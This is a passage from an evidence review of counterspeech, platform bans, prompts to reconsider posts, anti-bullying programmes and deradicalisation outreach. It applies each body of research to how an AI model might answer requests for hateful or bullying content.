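The result for opinions is less useful than it looks because Lasser and colleagues classified every tweet in this way, whether or not it opposed hate. One of their examples of an opinion is that most people don't care what policies are pursued. The finding may mean little more than that calm remarks tend to get calm answers. The first column also leaves out anyone who stopped posting in the discussion after the reply, even though the person replying may have wanted them to stop.

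The results for constructive comments don't show whether a correction would help with request C, where a user wants to hear that Jews control the banks. The category combines facts with honest questions, warnings and criticism of the other person's wording, and these may have different effects. The study also measured what people wrote next, and someone who replies angrily may still come to doubt the claim.

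The Twitter experiments are better evidence than Lasser and colleagues' German data on empathy appeals that name the group a tweet has hurt. These appeals succeeded in the experiments, which seems to conflict with the German result for mentions of groups, but Lasser and colleagues found too few of them to analyse separately. Most mentions of another group in their data were attacks on it, and even their "inclusionary" category mixed statements about common ground with praise for the writer's own side. The German data are more useful on tone. Anger, fear and disgust in a reply, which an assistant can easily avoid, were all followed by more hate in the same user's next tweet.

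### Newcomers who leave hate forums

A hostile reply could still be useful if it drove people away from a group that encourages hate. Researchers can study this on Reddit because it is divided into forums, called subreddits, some of which have existed mainly to attack women, Black people or others. In *No Love Among Haters*, Hickey, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) compared 25 hate subreddits with 25 ordinary ones. They matched newcomers whose first comment got a reply with newcomers whose first comment didn't, and checked who later posted in another thread. In ordinary subreddits, those who got a reply were 3% more likely to continue than those who didn't. In hate subreddits they were 2% less likely, and personal attacks were the feature of replies most strongly linked to leaving.

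This doesn't mean that insults are good counterspeech. The researchers attribute the attacks largely to the forums' own members, who were rude to each other as well as to outsiders. They also acknowledge that many of the attacked newcomers may have come to argue against the forum, so some of those who left may have been its critics.

A larger study, *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (Hickey, Fessler and colleagues, 2024), avoids this problem by including only newcomers whose first comment was hateful. It put 49,539 newcomers to 104 hate subreddits into matched groups of three. In each group, one newcomer had received counterspeech, one some other reply and one no reply. Counterspeech lowered the probability of posting in another thread by about two percentage points, whereas a hateful reply raised it by about three. The effect of counterspeech may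 be somewhat larger, because roughly a fifth of the replies the software labelled as counterspeech were something else.

The researchers found no evidence that hostility made counterspeech more effective. When they left out the hostile replies, the two-point effect remained. The estimate for hostile replies alone was too uncertain to show whether they drove people away or kept them there. The more hostile a reply was, the more likely it was to draw a hostile answer in the same thread. These data show no benefit to an assistant from being harsh.

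Hickey and colleagues suggest that many newcomers are only toying with hateful ideas. That would fit the Nigerian advertising trial, in which only the milder users clearly changed. The effect of hateful replies also matters for request C, because an assistant that confirms the user's belief gives the same kind of approval as a forum member does. The assistant offers no group to join, though, so its approval might have less effect.

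Whether a departure reduces harm depends on what the person does next, which neither study could observe. Some people may lose interest. Others may keep reading without posting, which at least means less hate for targets to see and less encouragement for other members. Others may move to a forum where nobody objects, leaving one of the few places where somebody contradicted them. The same could happen to a user who asks an assistant about Jews and banks, feels lectured and turns to a forum where people agree. It is therefore not necessarily a success when someone stops posting in a subreddit or stops using an assistant.

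### What happened after bans

Bans are the nearest large-scale parallel to an assistant's refusal because they deny users something, while counterspeech leaves them free to continue. In 2015 Reddit closed several subreddits for breaking its harassment policy, including r/fatpeoplehate, which mocked fat people, and r/CoonTown, which attacked Black people. Hickey and colleagues' data include about 56,000 users of r/fatpeoplehate and about 11,000 users of r/CoonTown.

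In *You Can't Stay Here*, Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues studied whether these closures reduced hateful behavior or only moved it to other parts of Reddit. Many former users of r/fatpeoplehate opened new forums, according to *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021), but Reddit quickly closed those too. Other users left the site, and those who stayed used less hate speech than before. This is a good result for Reddit, but it doesn't show what the people who left did elsewhere. BBC News' *Reddit Troll Ban Helped Cut Hateful Speech* raises the suspicion that some of the hate moved to "darker" parts of the internet.

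Reddit's next large wave of bans, in June 2020, is a closer parallel to refusal because it closed thousands of forums at once but let their users keep their accounts and use the rest of the site. In *Can hate speech be banned online?*, Di Lizia and Shevchenko (2026) analysed nearly all the comments on Reddit and concluded that such bans can reduce hate speech without making people use the site less. If the same were true of assistants, a company could refuse hateful requests without losing the users who make them, and its assistant could still give those users better answers.

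But the average can improve while some people get worse. In their review of earlier work, Hickey and colleagues cite studies in which some members of banned communities became more toxic elsewhere on Reddit. They also report that users shared more low-quality links after Reddit restricted and then banned r/The_Donald, a forum for supporters of Donald Trump. *When the Echo Chamber Shatters*, by Trujillo, Rosenblatt and colleagues, describes the evidence on community bans as mixed.

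Reddit also has a milder measure, the quarantine, which makes a forum harder to come across but leaves it open. *Quarantined! Examining the Effects of a Community-Wide Moderation Intervention on Reddit* (2020) explains that Reddit quarantines forums to keep people from seeing offensive material by accident and to warn members that their forum may be banned. Quarantines reduced activity by new users, according to Hickey and colleagues' review. So a modest obstacle can keep out people with only a casual interest. An AI assistant's refusal might likewise deter someone trying out an idea more than someone determined to publish it.

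### Displacement to other sites

After a ban, some communities rebuild on sites with looser rules. This displacement is the main reason to doubt that a ban's effect on one site equals its effect overall. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied it in 2021 for r/The_Donald and r/Incels, a misogynist forum, and Hickey and colleagues cite their work as evidence of displacement. In 2023, Horta Ribeiro's group found that deplatforming Parler, a lightly moderated social network, did not decrease its users' activity on fringe sites. In their earlier study, Hickey and colleagues also cite an analysis of several platforms in which removing hate from one could make it spread faster on others.

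It is unclear whether communities become more extreme after they move. If they do, total harm could still fall if enough members stay behind and fewer newcomers find the new site. It could also rise if a small group that moved becomes much more dangerous. Researchers can't tell which has happened by counting posts on the original site.

Refusing a request resembles banning a forum in that a company denies users something they want while substitutes remain available. Users can reword the request, much as members of r/fatpeoplehate opened new forums after Reddit banned theirs, or they can go to another service. Reddit could close the replacement forums because they were on its own site. The company behind an assistant can similarly block reworded requests, but it can't control what a competitor's model, or one running on the user's own computer, will write.

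Unlike a refusal, a ban breaks up a community whose members had been giving each other attention and approval, and it makes their old posts harder to find. A user whose request for a racist post is refused still has the same friends and audience. Refusals therefore probably achieve less than bans. They may also do less harm, because a refusal doesn't send a whole group to a more extreme site together, and the user keeps their account and a place to talk.

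It is also easier to find a substitute after an assistant refuses a request than after a forum is banned. Moving a forum takes organisation, and the forum loses members who don't follow. The user in request A needs only one other source for the text, and the teenager in request B doesn't need another source at all.

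## Trials on bullying, bystanders and second thoughts before sending

A refusal protects the classmate in request B only if the teenager also decides against writing the message without help. Several social networks have tried to encourage second thoughts by asking users to review a draft before posting it if software rates it as offensive. Of the situations researchers have tested on a large scale, this is the closest to request B, because in both the target hasn't read the message yet.

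### Prompts to reconsider a message

Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested a prompt to reconsider potentially offensive replies before sending them. The trial included 219,052 Twitter users and ran for six weeks. Twitter funded the research and employed all three researchers. Its software scored English-language replies to other users for threats, sexual harassment and personal attacks, and anyone who tried to send a high-scoring reply entered the experiment. Twitter showed a random half of these users their draft again and asked whether they wanted to review it. They could then send, edit or delete it. The control group saw no prompt.

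Users sent 69% of the prompted drafts unchanged, revised 22% and cancelled 9%. Of 100 revisions that the researchers checked, 37 were less offensive than the original, 60 were equally offensive and three were more offensive. Some users had only put asterisks in a swear word. The prompt therefore stopped or softened about 17% of the drafts it covered.

Over the six weeks, users in the prompted group sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies than the control group, or 5.8 per person instead of 6.2. The average user saw only about two prompts, which helps explain the small overall effect. The prompted group's total number of replies did not fall, whereas in the 2020 empathy experiment and the Nigerian advertising trial, people may have posted less hate only because they posted less of everything.

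The prompts also seem to have influenced what people wrote later. Compared with the control group, 4.3% fewer users in the prompted group wrote a second offensive draft, and 12.9% fewer wrote a fifth. These figures may overstate the change, because the software that triggered the prompts also counted the offensive drafts. A user who learned to disguise swear words might have avoided both the prompt and the count.

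Users were most likely to revise or cancel a draft the first time they saw the prompt, and increasingly sent their drafts unchanged after that. People who wrote five or more offensive drafts during the experiment cancelled 11% of their first ones, the same share as people who wrote only one. So people who often use hateful language may still reconsider when the interruption is new, but an assistant that gives the same answer every time may lose any influence it had.

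*A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* cites a study of such prompts that another platform ran on its own users. About half of those prompted revised their comment or decided not to post it. That figure probably overstates how well the prompt worked, since revisions can be as trivial as some of the Twitter revisions in *Reconsidering Tweets*.

### Tests with teenagers

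In *Thinking before posting?*, Van Royen, Poels and colleagues (2017) asked 321 adolescents aged 15 and 16 how likely they were to harass someone on a social network, showed them one of three messages encouraging them to reconsider, and then asked again. All three messages lowered the intention to harass, but so did a delay with no message.

The result for the delay suggests that part of the benefit comes from having time to calm down, regardless of what the message on the screen says. Katsaros and colleagues designed Twitter's prompt for a similar reason, to reach people in a "hot state" who might later regret what they had posted. Twitter didn't test a delay without a question, so its experiment can't separate the effect of the pause from the effect of the question. Van Royen and colleagues measured only intentions, and a teenager who has just answered questions about harassment may give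 a more respectable answer the second time. Still, if a pause helps, an assistant could create one by asking a question before offering anything else.

Roblox, a games platform with many young users, tested warnings and time-outs in its text chat. *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (2026) reports that they reduced the number of messages the platform's filter blocked by 5% and the number of penalties following abuse reports by 6%. The filter already replaced forbidden text with hash marks, so the experiments seem to measure the effect of adding a warning to a block, which is similar to adding a reason to an AI assistant's refusal. But Roblox combined the warnings with time-outs, and it gives neither the number of users nor the statistical uncertainty.

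*Are Nudges Effective At Promoting Prosocial Behavior Online?* describes a recent preregistered experiment in which researchers at the University of Milan-Bicocca tested seven kinds of message on more than 4,000 Americans. The messages included reminders of social norms, suggestions to cool down and appeals to empathy. None reduced hate speech, although participants engaged more with harmless content. Perhaps a message has more effect when it appears beside a person's own draft, as it did on Twitter.

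These results suggest that a refusal could also give the user a reason and a moment to reconsider. They are not a good argument for replacing the refusal with a prompt such as "Are you sure?" Twitter let users make the final decision, and most went ahead. An assistant that used such a prompt before writing a humiliating message would still write it for most of the people who asked.

### Why witnesses stay silent or step in

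Research on bullying pays as much attention to the people watching as to the bully. Much of it uses a model that the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley developed to explain why people who witness an emergency often do nothing. A bystander must go through five steps:

1. Notice what is happening.
2. Interpret it as a situation in which someone needs help.
3. Take responsibility for helping.
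4. Know how to help.
5. Act.

If the teenager in request B posted the message in a class group chat, classmates might not object because they scroll past it, take it for a joke, assume somebody else will object, don't know what to write, or are too frightened to reply. *Implementation Strategies for a Technology-Based Bullying Bystander Intervention (STAC-T)* cites research in which up to 80% of students report witnessing bullying, but only 20–30% of witnesses intervene. One reason is that they don't know what to do.

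The third step is harder when many people are watching, since each can leave the job to the others. Dominic DiFranzo and colleagues at Cornell University tried to counter this through a social network's design. They built a simulated site for sharing photographs of food and showed nearly 300 participants four bullying messages, according to a Cornell press release on Newswise. The site told some participants how large their audience was and notified them that other users could see what they had read. These participants felt more accountable and more responsible for flagging the abuse, which made them more likely to intervene.

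Asking people to imagine the victim's position can help too. In Carvalho and Pinto's *How can we boost the reporting of online hate speech?*, 226 people in Portugal took part in what they believed was a tournament between university teams. A hateful message then appeared in the team chat, aimed at a member who was recognisably an immigrant. Participants were more likely to report it if the researchers had prompted them to take the victim's viewpoint.

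Reporting a message takes less courage than answering it, and a single answer may achieve little. *Bystanders’ collective responses set the norm against hate speech*, by Zapata, Sulik and colleagues, reports two online experiments with British participants. In these experiments, opposition from bystanders changed how harmful an incident seemed only when a majority of those present joined in.

### School programmes

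Schools can work on all five steps over many months. The best-studied programme is Finland's KiVa, for pupils aged 7 to 15. Its designers start from the idea that bullies want status and that onlookers reward them by laughing or doing nothing. Lessons teach pupils to recognise and respond to bullying, and separate measures deal with individual cases.

The first randomised trial took place in 2007–2008. According to *Understanding the situation of bystanders to inform anti-bullying interventions*, 39 Finnish schools with 4,207 pupils used KiVa, and another 39 with 4,030 pupils served as controls. *The Effectiveness of the KiVa Bullying Prevention Program in Wales, UK* gives the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In KiVa schools, the odds that a pupil reported being a victim were 0.68 times those in control schools,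 and the odds of bullying others were 0.82 times as high. If 20% of pupils in the control schools reported being victims, an odds ratio of 0.68 would mean that about 15% did in the KiVa schools.

The effect on bystanders was less lasting. Partway through the trial, pupils in KiVa schools showed more empathy and defended victims more often than pupils in control schools, but both differences were gone by the next measurement. KiVa pupils did help bullies less, so the program may have worked more by reducing support for bullies than by getting witnesses to defend victims.

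Bezerra, Florêncio and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a pooled analysis, *Effects of bystander interventions on school bullying*. They reviewed 23 controlled studies of programmes that involved bystanders, but could combine only two or three for each result in this table, which compares pupils in the programmes with control groups. The third column gives the *95% confidence interval*, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data.

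| Outcome | Estimated effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils who bully others | 25% fewer | 5% to 40% fewer |
| Pupils who are victims | 37% fewer | 1% to 60% fewer |
| Pupils who bully others online | 7% fewer | 39% fewer to 40% more |
| Defending and other positive behavior by bystanders | No significant change | 0.18 points lower to 0.30 higher |
| Asking for help or telling an adult | No significant change | 0.43 points lower to 0.37 higher |

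Bezerra and colleagues rate the evidence for the first two results as highly certain. That seems generous for the second result, since its interval almost reaches zero and they judged one of its three studies to have a high risk of bias. The online result, which matters most for request B, is too imprecise to show whether the programmes help.

A 2012 meta-analysis cited in the newer one found a small average increase in bystander intervention (0.20 SD) across 12 studies with 12,784 pupils. The effect was 0.43 SD among high-school students and 0.14 SD among younger ones. The newer analysis doesn't refute this, because it pooled fewer studies of defending victims and its estimates are imprecise.

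The school programmes also have many parts, so a fall in bullying could come from the lessons for bystanders, from teachers taking complaints more seriously, or from how staff deal with bullies. Support for teachers may matter as well. Of the eight KiVa evaluations that Bezerra and colleagues reviewed, only the Welsh trial found no significant benefit. *Participants' Roles in Bullying Among 7–11 Year Olds* describes a later trial across the UK in which trainers met staff every term and KiVa significantly reduced bullying after one year.

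Changing how young people feel about abuse may not be enough to make them intervene. Borgna, Charitopoulou and Miglio (2026), in *Less prejudiced but still not intervening*, ran a randomised trial of a classroom programme on online hate speech with 973 Italian students aged 13 to 20. The programme made them less indifferent to hate speech and less prejudiced against Black people and overweight people, but they remained reluctant to intervene. The obstacles that came up in classroom discussions included the social repercussions of confronting someone online and doubt that institutions would respond.

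Judging an assistant by what its users say afterwards can be misleading. A teenager might sincerely agree that a message would hurt a classmate and still send it because friends are waiting to see it. Bullies and witnesses face different obstacles, but for both, the social pressure can remain just as strong after their feelings change.

### When a chatbot answers hate in front of others

A platform could have a chatbot object to hate speech when people won't, since a chatbot doesn't have to fear how classmates will react. In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined how bystanders respond to this. Their 52 participants were Chinese internet users aged 18 to 27, nearly all students, who opposed hate speech but usually kept quiet about it. On an imitation of the question-and-answer site Zhihu, participants read a hateful post about a group such as women or nurses, and then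 a reply from "Civilbot", which was labelled as the platform's bot. GPT-5 wrote the replies.

The researchers tested eight reply strategies, covering every combination of question or statement, positive or negative tone, and appeal to reason or emotion. Every participant rated all eight, each in answer to a different post.

Participants rated the replies 3.33 out of 5 on average for credibility, but only 2.84 for the strength of their reasons. Replies that appealed to reason did better than emotional ones on both quality and acceptance, though the advantage in quality was clear only when the tone was positive and was not significant when it was negative. None of the three variations significantly changed participants' willingness to join in countering hate or their confidence about doing so.

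This is a weak reason for an assistant to give up empathy appeals. The "emotional" replies included both denunciations of the author and sympathy for the target, and the study didn't compare the two. Several participants objected specifically to a machine claiming solidarity, and one said of Civilbot's declarations of support that "it's just typing words". Concrete emotional replies could still succeed, such as one that reminded a participant of what nurses had done during the COVID-19 pandemic. An assistant could likewise describe how a classmate might feel without claiming any feelings of its own.

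The participants also differed from people who make hateful requests. They already disagreed with the posts and were judging arguments aimed at someone else, so their ratings don't show what would persuade the people who wrote the posts.

In interviews, participants described four ways Civilbot affected their behavior. A good reply from the bot gave some of them ideas for their own reply, while others felt they no longer needed to act. A poor reply discouraged some, who thought that if an AI couldn't answer the post, neither could they, and prompted others to correct the reply. People who feared conflict were often happy to "like" the bot's comment and do nothing more. The study can't show how common each reaction is, but it points to a plausible risk that bots will replace human action.

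### Is an assistant a bystander?

The assistant in request B resembles a bystander in some ways, because it learns of the plan before anyone else and could do something about it. But it doesn't face some of the usual obstacles to intervening. The user describes the plan, so the assistant will almost certainly notice it. There is no other witness to take responsibility, and no classmates will turn on the assistant if it objects. The second step is still difficult, because the assistant may not know whether the "victim" is a close friend who will enjoy the joke.

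But bystanders influence a bully mainly through the bully's status in the group, which rises when they laugh and falls when they disapprove. In a private chat, the assistant has no audience to win over, and its disapproval won't make the teenager less popular. The results of KiVa and of DiFranzo's experiment depend on relationships or audiences that the assistant doesn't have.

The assistant is also more than an onlooker, because the teenager has asked it to take part. *A Large-Scale Replication of the Effectiveness of the KiVa Antibullying Program* lists what pupils around a bully can do: assist or reinforce the bully, ignore the situation, or defend the victim. Writing the message would assist the bully, and agreeing that the classmate deserves it would reinforce the bully even if the assistant didn't write the message. A bare refusal withholds assistance but otherwise resembles ignoring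 the situation. To defend the classmate, the assistant would have to try to change what the teenager does next.

"Potential accomplice" therefore describes the assistant better than "bystander". It also makes the case for refusing simpler, because the assistant can decline without volunteering for anything.

A friend asked for the same help could also become an accomplice, but might know both sides, object in person or warn the classmate. If teenagers ask assistants instead, the classmate loses that possible protector even when the assistant refuses. The reactions to Civilbot suggest a similar problem in public discussions, but nobody has measured whether it happens with private requests.

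Researchers have tested some of the things an assistant could do beyond refusing, though mostly in other settings.

| What the assistant could do | Nearest test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the user to reconsider | Twitter's prompt, in Katsaros and colleagues | 6.4% fewer offensive replies |
| Create a pause | Delay without a message, in Van Royen and colleagues | Lower intention to harass |
| Describe how the target would feel | Public replies to hateful tweets | More deletions in two experiments, fewer in a third |
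| Ask what happened | Chatbot conversations in *Taming Toxic Talk* | Broader questions drew less hostility; no detectable change in later behavior |
| Help with the underlying quarrel | No separate test | Unknown |
| Suggest a trusted adult | School programmes for witnesses, in Bezerra and colleagues | No significant increase in asking for help |

The wording of the refusal itself is a separate question, which other experiments address.

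Asking users what happened can easily become an accusation. The bots in *Taming Toxic Talk* opened their conversations in two ways. In the first wave, the bot brought up the user's toxic comment, which Reddit moderators had removed, and asked, "Why do you think you wrote that?" About 29% of the conversations included hostility, and 12% included some reflection by the user on their own behavior. In the second wave, the bot had a more casual tone and opened with a broader question, such as what makes an online conversation productive. Hostility fell to 11% and reflection rose to 34%.

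The researchers did not assign users to the two waves at random, and only 9% of those invited took part in the second, compared with 20% in the first, so the second wave may have attracted more agreeable people. Neither approach detectably changed behavior. Over the four weeks after moderators removed the comment, users who had talked to a bot were no less toxic than a control group who had agreed to take part but had no conversation. The conversations were short, typically three messages from each side, and the bots used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A current assistant might do better, but the experiment is a strong reason not to treat a thoughtful conversation as proof that a user's behavior has changed.

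For request B, "What happened between you two?" is probably a better opening than "Why do you want to hurt him?" It gives the teenager less to defend, and the answer might reveal a grievance the assistant can help with.

*Helping with the quarrel* could mean drafting a message that tells the classmate what he did and asks him to stop. The Reddit bots often offered this kind of advice. One user who had just justified an insult replied "Sure!!!" when the bot offered to suggest more constructive ways to raise his concerns. The researchers didn't test the advice separately from the rest of the conversation, and they didn't measure what the people on the other side thought.

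The assistant also has to help change the purpose of the message. Roblox now rewrites profanity automatically, so "Hurry tf up!" might become "Hurry up!" This works because the request is innocent. Removing the swear words from a message meant to humiliate someone would still leave it humiliating. The assistant would need to find another aim that the teenager cares about, such as getting an apology, and no trial has shown how often that succeeds.

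*Suggesting a trusted adult* has the least direct support. The school studies measured whether witnesses sought help, and a teenager who is planning to bully someone has an extra reason to keep teachers out of it. The teenager might be more open to the suggestion if it were about their own complaint, especially if the classmate had been bullying them. Even then, the Italian students' distrust of institutions suggests that some teenagers would not expect this to help, and an assistant can't make sure that a teacher will listen.

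## Evaluations of deradicalisation messages and referral to help

A trusted adult may be able to help a teenager who is angry with a classmate, but a user who praises a mass shooting may need someone with specialist training. People who work against violent extremism have tried three ways of reaching such users online, each based on a different idea of how people change.

- *Counter-narratives* are videos, articles or stories for a broad audience that challenge an extremist group's account of the world. Their makers assume that people come to support violence partly because a story persuaded them, so a different story can weaken that support.
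- The *Redirect Method* shows such material to people who are searching for extremist content. It assumes that some of them are still undecided and will watch something else if it deals with the same subject.
- In *one-to-one conversation*, a counsellor or former extremist privately contacts someone who already supports a violent movement. The assumption is that extremists recruit through personal trust, so it may take personal trust to draw someone away.

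An assistant could attempt all three in a single chat, but researchers have evaluated them separately and measured different things.

### Counter-narratives

Carthy, Doody and colleagues (2020), in *Counter‐narratives for the prevention of violent radicalisation*, reviewed 19 studies for the Campbell Collaboration, which publishes reviews of evidence on social policy. Most of the participants were school or university students. In the 11 randomised trials with usable data, counter-narratives reduced what the reviewers call risk factors for radicalisation by an average of 0.38 SD. Seven other studies compared people's answers before and after, with no control group, and found no significant change. The results of the randomised trials varied with the risk factor:

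| Risk factor | Average change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the other group as dangerous | 0.60 SD less | 0.15 to 1.05 less |
| Hostility towards the other group | 0.36 SD less | 0.24 to 0.48 less |
| Seeing the other group's values or interests as a threat to one's own | No clear change | 1.16 less to 1.85 more |

Carthy and colleagues counted only three studies as measuring violent intent. None found an effect, and the reviewers rightly call this inconclusive. One study asked American students whether they supported US military action in Muslim countries, and the other two asked people how much they agreed with extremist statements. Answers to these questions don't show whether someone intends to commit violence.

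Many of the trials were about ordinary prejudice. In one, participants read a newspaper article that portrayed African Americans as gentle and successful in business. The review is therefore more useful for answering the user in request C, who believes that Jews control the banks, than for answering a user who is planning an attack. It suggests that positive examples of a group's members can make people less hostile, at least in their answers to questionnaires.

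When Americans watched film and television clips of Muslims helping others, they became more willing to have contact with Muslims, but their scores for "social stigma" rose by 1.68 SD. That measure included the statement that most people would think less of a Muslim, so the clips may have made participants more aware of other people's prejudice without increasing their own. In a similar trial, Israeli pupils read about Poles who had rescued Jews during the Holocaust and came to see Poles as more like themselves (0.51 SD). The pupils had also met a Polish person who presented the stories. Carthy and colleagues suspect that this meeting caused the change, and an AI assistant can't provide one.

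Evaluations of real campaigns give less reason for optimism. Treacy, Reed and Glazzard (2024), in *A systematic integrative review of counter-messaging communication campaigns*, found 30 evaluations of 25 campaigns and rated 21 of the evaluations as low quality. Only three evaluations directly measured attitudes to extremism. Two found no significant difference, and the third found that some attitudes improved while others got worse. People in the third who had seen the campaign agreed more with its messages, but this agreement was not significantly linked to the outcomes related to extremism. Similarly, a user might accept every point an AI assistant makes and still support a violent group.

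Several campaigns also seem to have reached mainly people who already opposed extremist violence. Others made people suspicious about who had paid for them, and some viewers dismissed them as anti-Islamic propaganda. Users might be just as suspicious of a technology company's assistant, though none of these studies tested that.

### What the Redirect Method does and what its evaluators counted

Moonshot, a company that works against online extremism, developed the Redirect Method with Jigsaw, a sister company of Google. It has three steps:

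1. Staff list search terms that suggest an appetite for extremist material. In a US campaign, a search for "The Turner Diaries", a white supremacist novel, did not trigger an advertisement, because the person might only be curious about it. A search for "Turner Diaries PDF" did.
2. An advertisement appears above the ordinary search results. Titles such as "The Truth About Jihad" and "Fight for Your Culture?" don't reveal which side the material takes.
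3. Anyone who clicks sees a playlist of videos, which may include former extremists explaining why they left or religious figures arguing against violence.

Moonshot's *The Redirect* explains that the company chooses videos on the subject people searched for because people tend to leave if an advertisement leads to something very different. For an assistant, this would mean answering the question behind a request rather than changing the subject. But the Redirect Method leaves the ordinary search results on the page, so evaluations of it can't show how people react when someone refuses their request and offers an alternative.

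The pilot ran from August 2015 to March 2016, and Moonshot has since used the method in more than 39 countries, according to the Radicalisation Awareness Network's *RAN Collection practice template* (2023). Todd Helmus and Kurt Klein evaluated the pilot in 2018 for the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Chicago Policy Review's *Can Online Ads Help Prevent Violent Extremism?* reports that 3.2% of people who saw an advertisement aimed at searches for jihadist material clicked on it, and 2.2% of those who saw one aimed at searches for far-right material did. The average for all advertising was 3.2%. People then watched for an average of 10 to 59 seconds, depending on the playlist. Helmus and Klein could not show whether this changed what people believed or did.

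*The Search for Extremism*, the Washington Institute's summary of a meeting, includes two organisers' account of another campaign, which ran in the United States between May and November 2019. The advertisements appeared more than 200,000 times and drew over 4,000 clicks from people searching for white supremacist material and over 500 from people searching for Islamist material. Viewers watched about 6,000 minutes of video, or less than a minute and a half per click. The organisers acknowledged that they didn't know whether people had changed their minds or were "hate watching".

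They saw promise in the rise in engagement after a gunman killed people in El Paso, Texas, during the campaign. Advertisements against white supremacism appeared 104% more often, clicks on them rose by 59%, and people spent 224% more time watching one of the playlists. But clicks rose less than appearances, so the proportion of people who clicked fell by about a fifth. Some of the new searchers may also have wanted to understand the attack rather than find propaganda supporting it.

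None of these counts measures a change of mind. An *impression* records only that an advertisement appeared on a screen. A click may come from a sympathiser who expects to find propaganda, especially when the title is ambiguous. Someone may watch a video to the end because it is persuasive or because they enjoy despising the speaker. The organisers argued that people could otherwise have spent that time on extremist material, but a viewer can watch both. A company would face the same problem if it counted how many users opened a link its assistant had offered.

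Helmus and Klein proposed two better measures. Advertisements could include a phone number or another way to contact a counsellor, since asking for help is a stronger sign of interest than watching a video. Researchers could also compare what people post before and after they click, though that comparison would still need a control group.

Randomly withholding the advertisements from some searchers would provide a comparison group. *New Models for Deploying Counterspeech* describes a project by Facebook and non-governmental organisations to use A/B testing, which shows different versions to different users, to measure how counterspeech affected people who engaged with Islamist terrorist content. RAND notes in *Evaluating Programs That Counter Violent Extremism* that programmes in this field have not used randomised designs extensively.

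### Private conversations with people who support extremism

*One to One Online Interventions* (Frenett and Dow, 2016) describes a pilot by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London-based research organisation, in which former extremists sent private Facebook messages to people who seemed to support violent far-right or Islamist movements. They sent 76 messages, and more than 60% of the recipients saw them. Of those who did, 59% reacted, but this figure includes people who blocked the sender or changed their privacy settings.

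Casual and sentimental messages got replies more than 80% of the time, but this is weak evidence because so few messages were divided among several tones. Leaving an offer open can be worthwhile. In one exchange, the recipient refused help, the former extremist didn't insist, and a week later the recipient wrote back to ask for help.

*Counter Conversations* (Davey, Birdwell and Skellett, 2018) reports on a larger trial, partly funded by Facebook. ISD started with people who commented on public Facebook pages associated with extremists. Software searched the comments for violent and dehumanising language, and staff then examined a sample of profiles for further signs, such as extremist profile pictures. Professional counsellors, former extremists and survivors of extremist violence wrote to the people selected.

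| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Commented on the chosen pages | Over 42,000 |
| Appeared to use violent or dehumanising language, according to software | About 7,000 |
| Sampled for closer examination | 1,600 |
| Selected by staff | 814 |
| Received a message | 569 |
| Replied | 112 |
| Sustained a conversation of five or more messages | 76 |
| Showed possible signs of a positive effect | 8 |

Davey and colleagues emphasise that about one in ten sustained conversations showed a positive sign, equivalent to 1.4% of the people who received a message. Positive signs included a person saying the conversation had changed their views or asking to continue it by phone or in person. Two in five of those who suggested they had changed their minds (at most about three people) stopped posting extremist content on their Facebook page. The study had no control group, and Davey and colleagues point out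 that someone might stop posting publicly but keep reading extremist material in private.

People aged 18 to 30 were the most likely to reply, and did so more than four times as often as those over 60. This probably explains why the Islamists, who were mostly young, replied more often than the far-right group (26% against 16%). Facebook put messages from strangers in a separate inbox that older users may not have known about. An assistant doesn't have this problem, because the user has started the conversation.

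The results on tone are less clear. Argumentative opening messages seemed to draw more replies from the far right, while "meditative" ones did better with Islamists. But the people writing the messages chose their own tone, so a good result may reflect the writer's skill rather than the tone. Tone was not notably related to whether a conversation continued. Forceful arguments got replies, but those conversations were less likely to show positive signs.

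The writer with the longest and most promising conversations began by showing interest, with questions such as "Could you tell me more about what you are sharing", and then gently offered an opposing view. Writers who avoided the subject by making small talk, about Jane Austen for example, had much shorter conversations, and all eight conversations with positive signs dealt explicitly with extremism. This fits the finding in *Taming Toxic Talk* that broader questions met less hostility than questions about why a user had written a toxic comment. These results suggest that an assistant should ask what draws the user to a movement and be willing to discuss the answer.

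Quick replies were also associated with longer conversations. The fastest writer sustained more than 80% of them. An assistant always answers quickly, but this writer's skill may also have contributed to the result. Long conversations are also not necessarily useful.

ISD's writers had to explain the project if a recipient asked about it. This happened seven times, and each time the recipient broke off contact or became aggressive. Seven cases are too few to establish a rule, and the recipients may have felt betrayed on learning that a friendly stranger had a hidden purpose. Still, the result suggests that users may reject an assistant's open attempt to deradicalise them. But an assistant that hid its purpose would be manipulating them and would lose their trust if they found out.

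Davey and colleagues also acknowledge that contact could harden someone's views. Some people blocked the writers or responded aggressively, and the trial could not show what happened to their beliefs afterwards.

### Referral from chatbots

No organisation could employ enough counsellors to talk to every user who says something worrying, so some people now hope that a chatbot could start the conversation and pass the user to a person. ThroughLine, a New Zealand company hired by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, already does something similar for users who seem at risk of self-harm, domestic violence or an eating disorder, directing them to a suitable service. It maintains a network of 1,600 helplines in 180 countries.

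In April 2026, Reuters' *Crisis contractor for OpenAI, Anthropic eyes a move to combat extremism* reported that ThroughLine wanted to expand its crisis support work to cover violent extremism. It was in discussions about getting guidance from the Christchurch Call, an initiative against online extremism formed after the 2019 terrorist attack in New Zealand. ThroughLine's tool would probably combine a specially trained chatbot with referrals to mental health services staffed by people.

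ThroughLine was testing the technology but had set no release date, and Reuters reported no results. ThroughLine's founder, Elliot Taylor, had not decided whether the tool would alert the authorities about dangerous users. An adviser to the Christchurch Call also hoped to offer it to parents and gaming forum moderators, who would use it to get advice about someone else.

*Artificial Intelligence, Disengagement, and Terrorism Prevention* (Champion, 2026) describes two other chatbots that are already in use. In France, the organisation CAPRI has one that answers questions from families who fear that a relative is becoming radicalised, and refers them to professionals when necessary. About 50 people use it each month, and CAPRI estimates that 20% of them genuinely need help.

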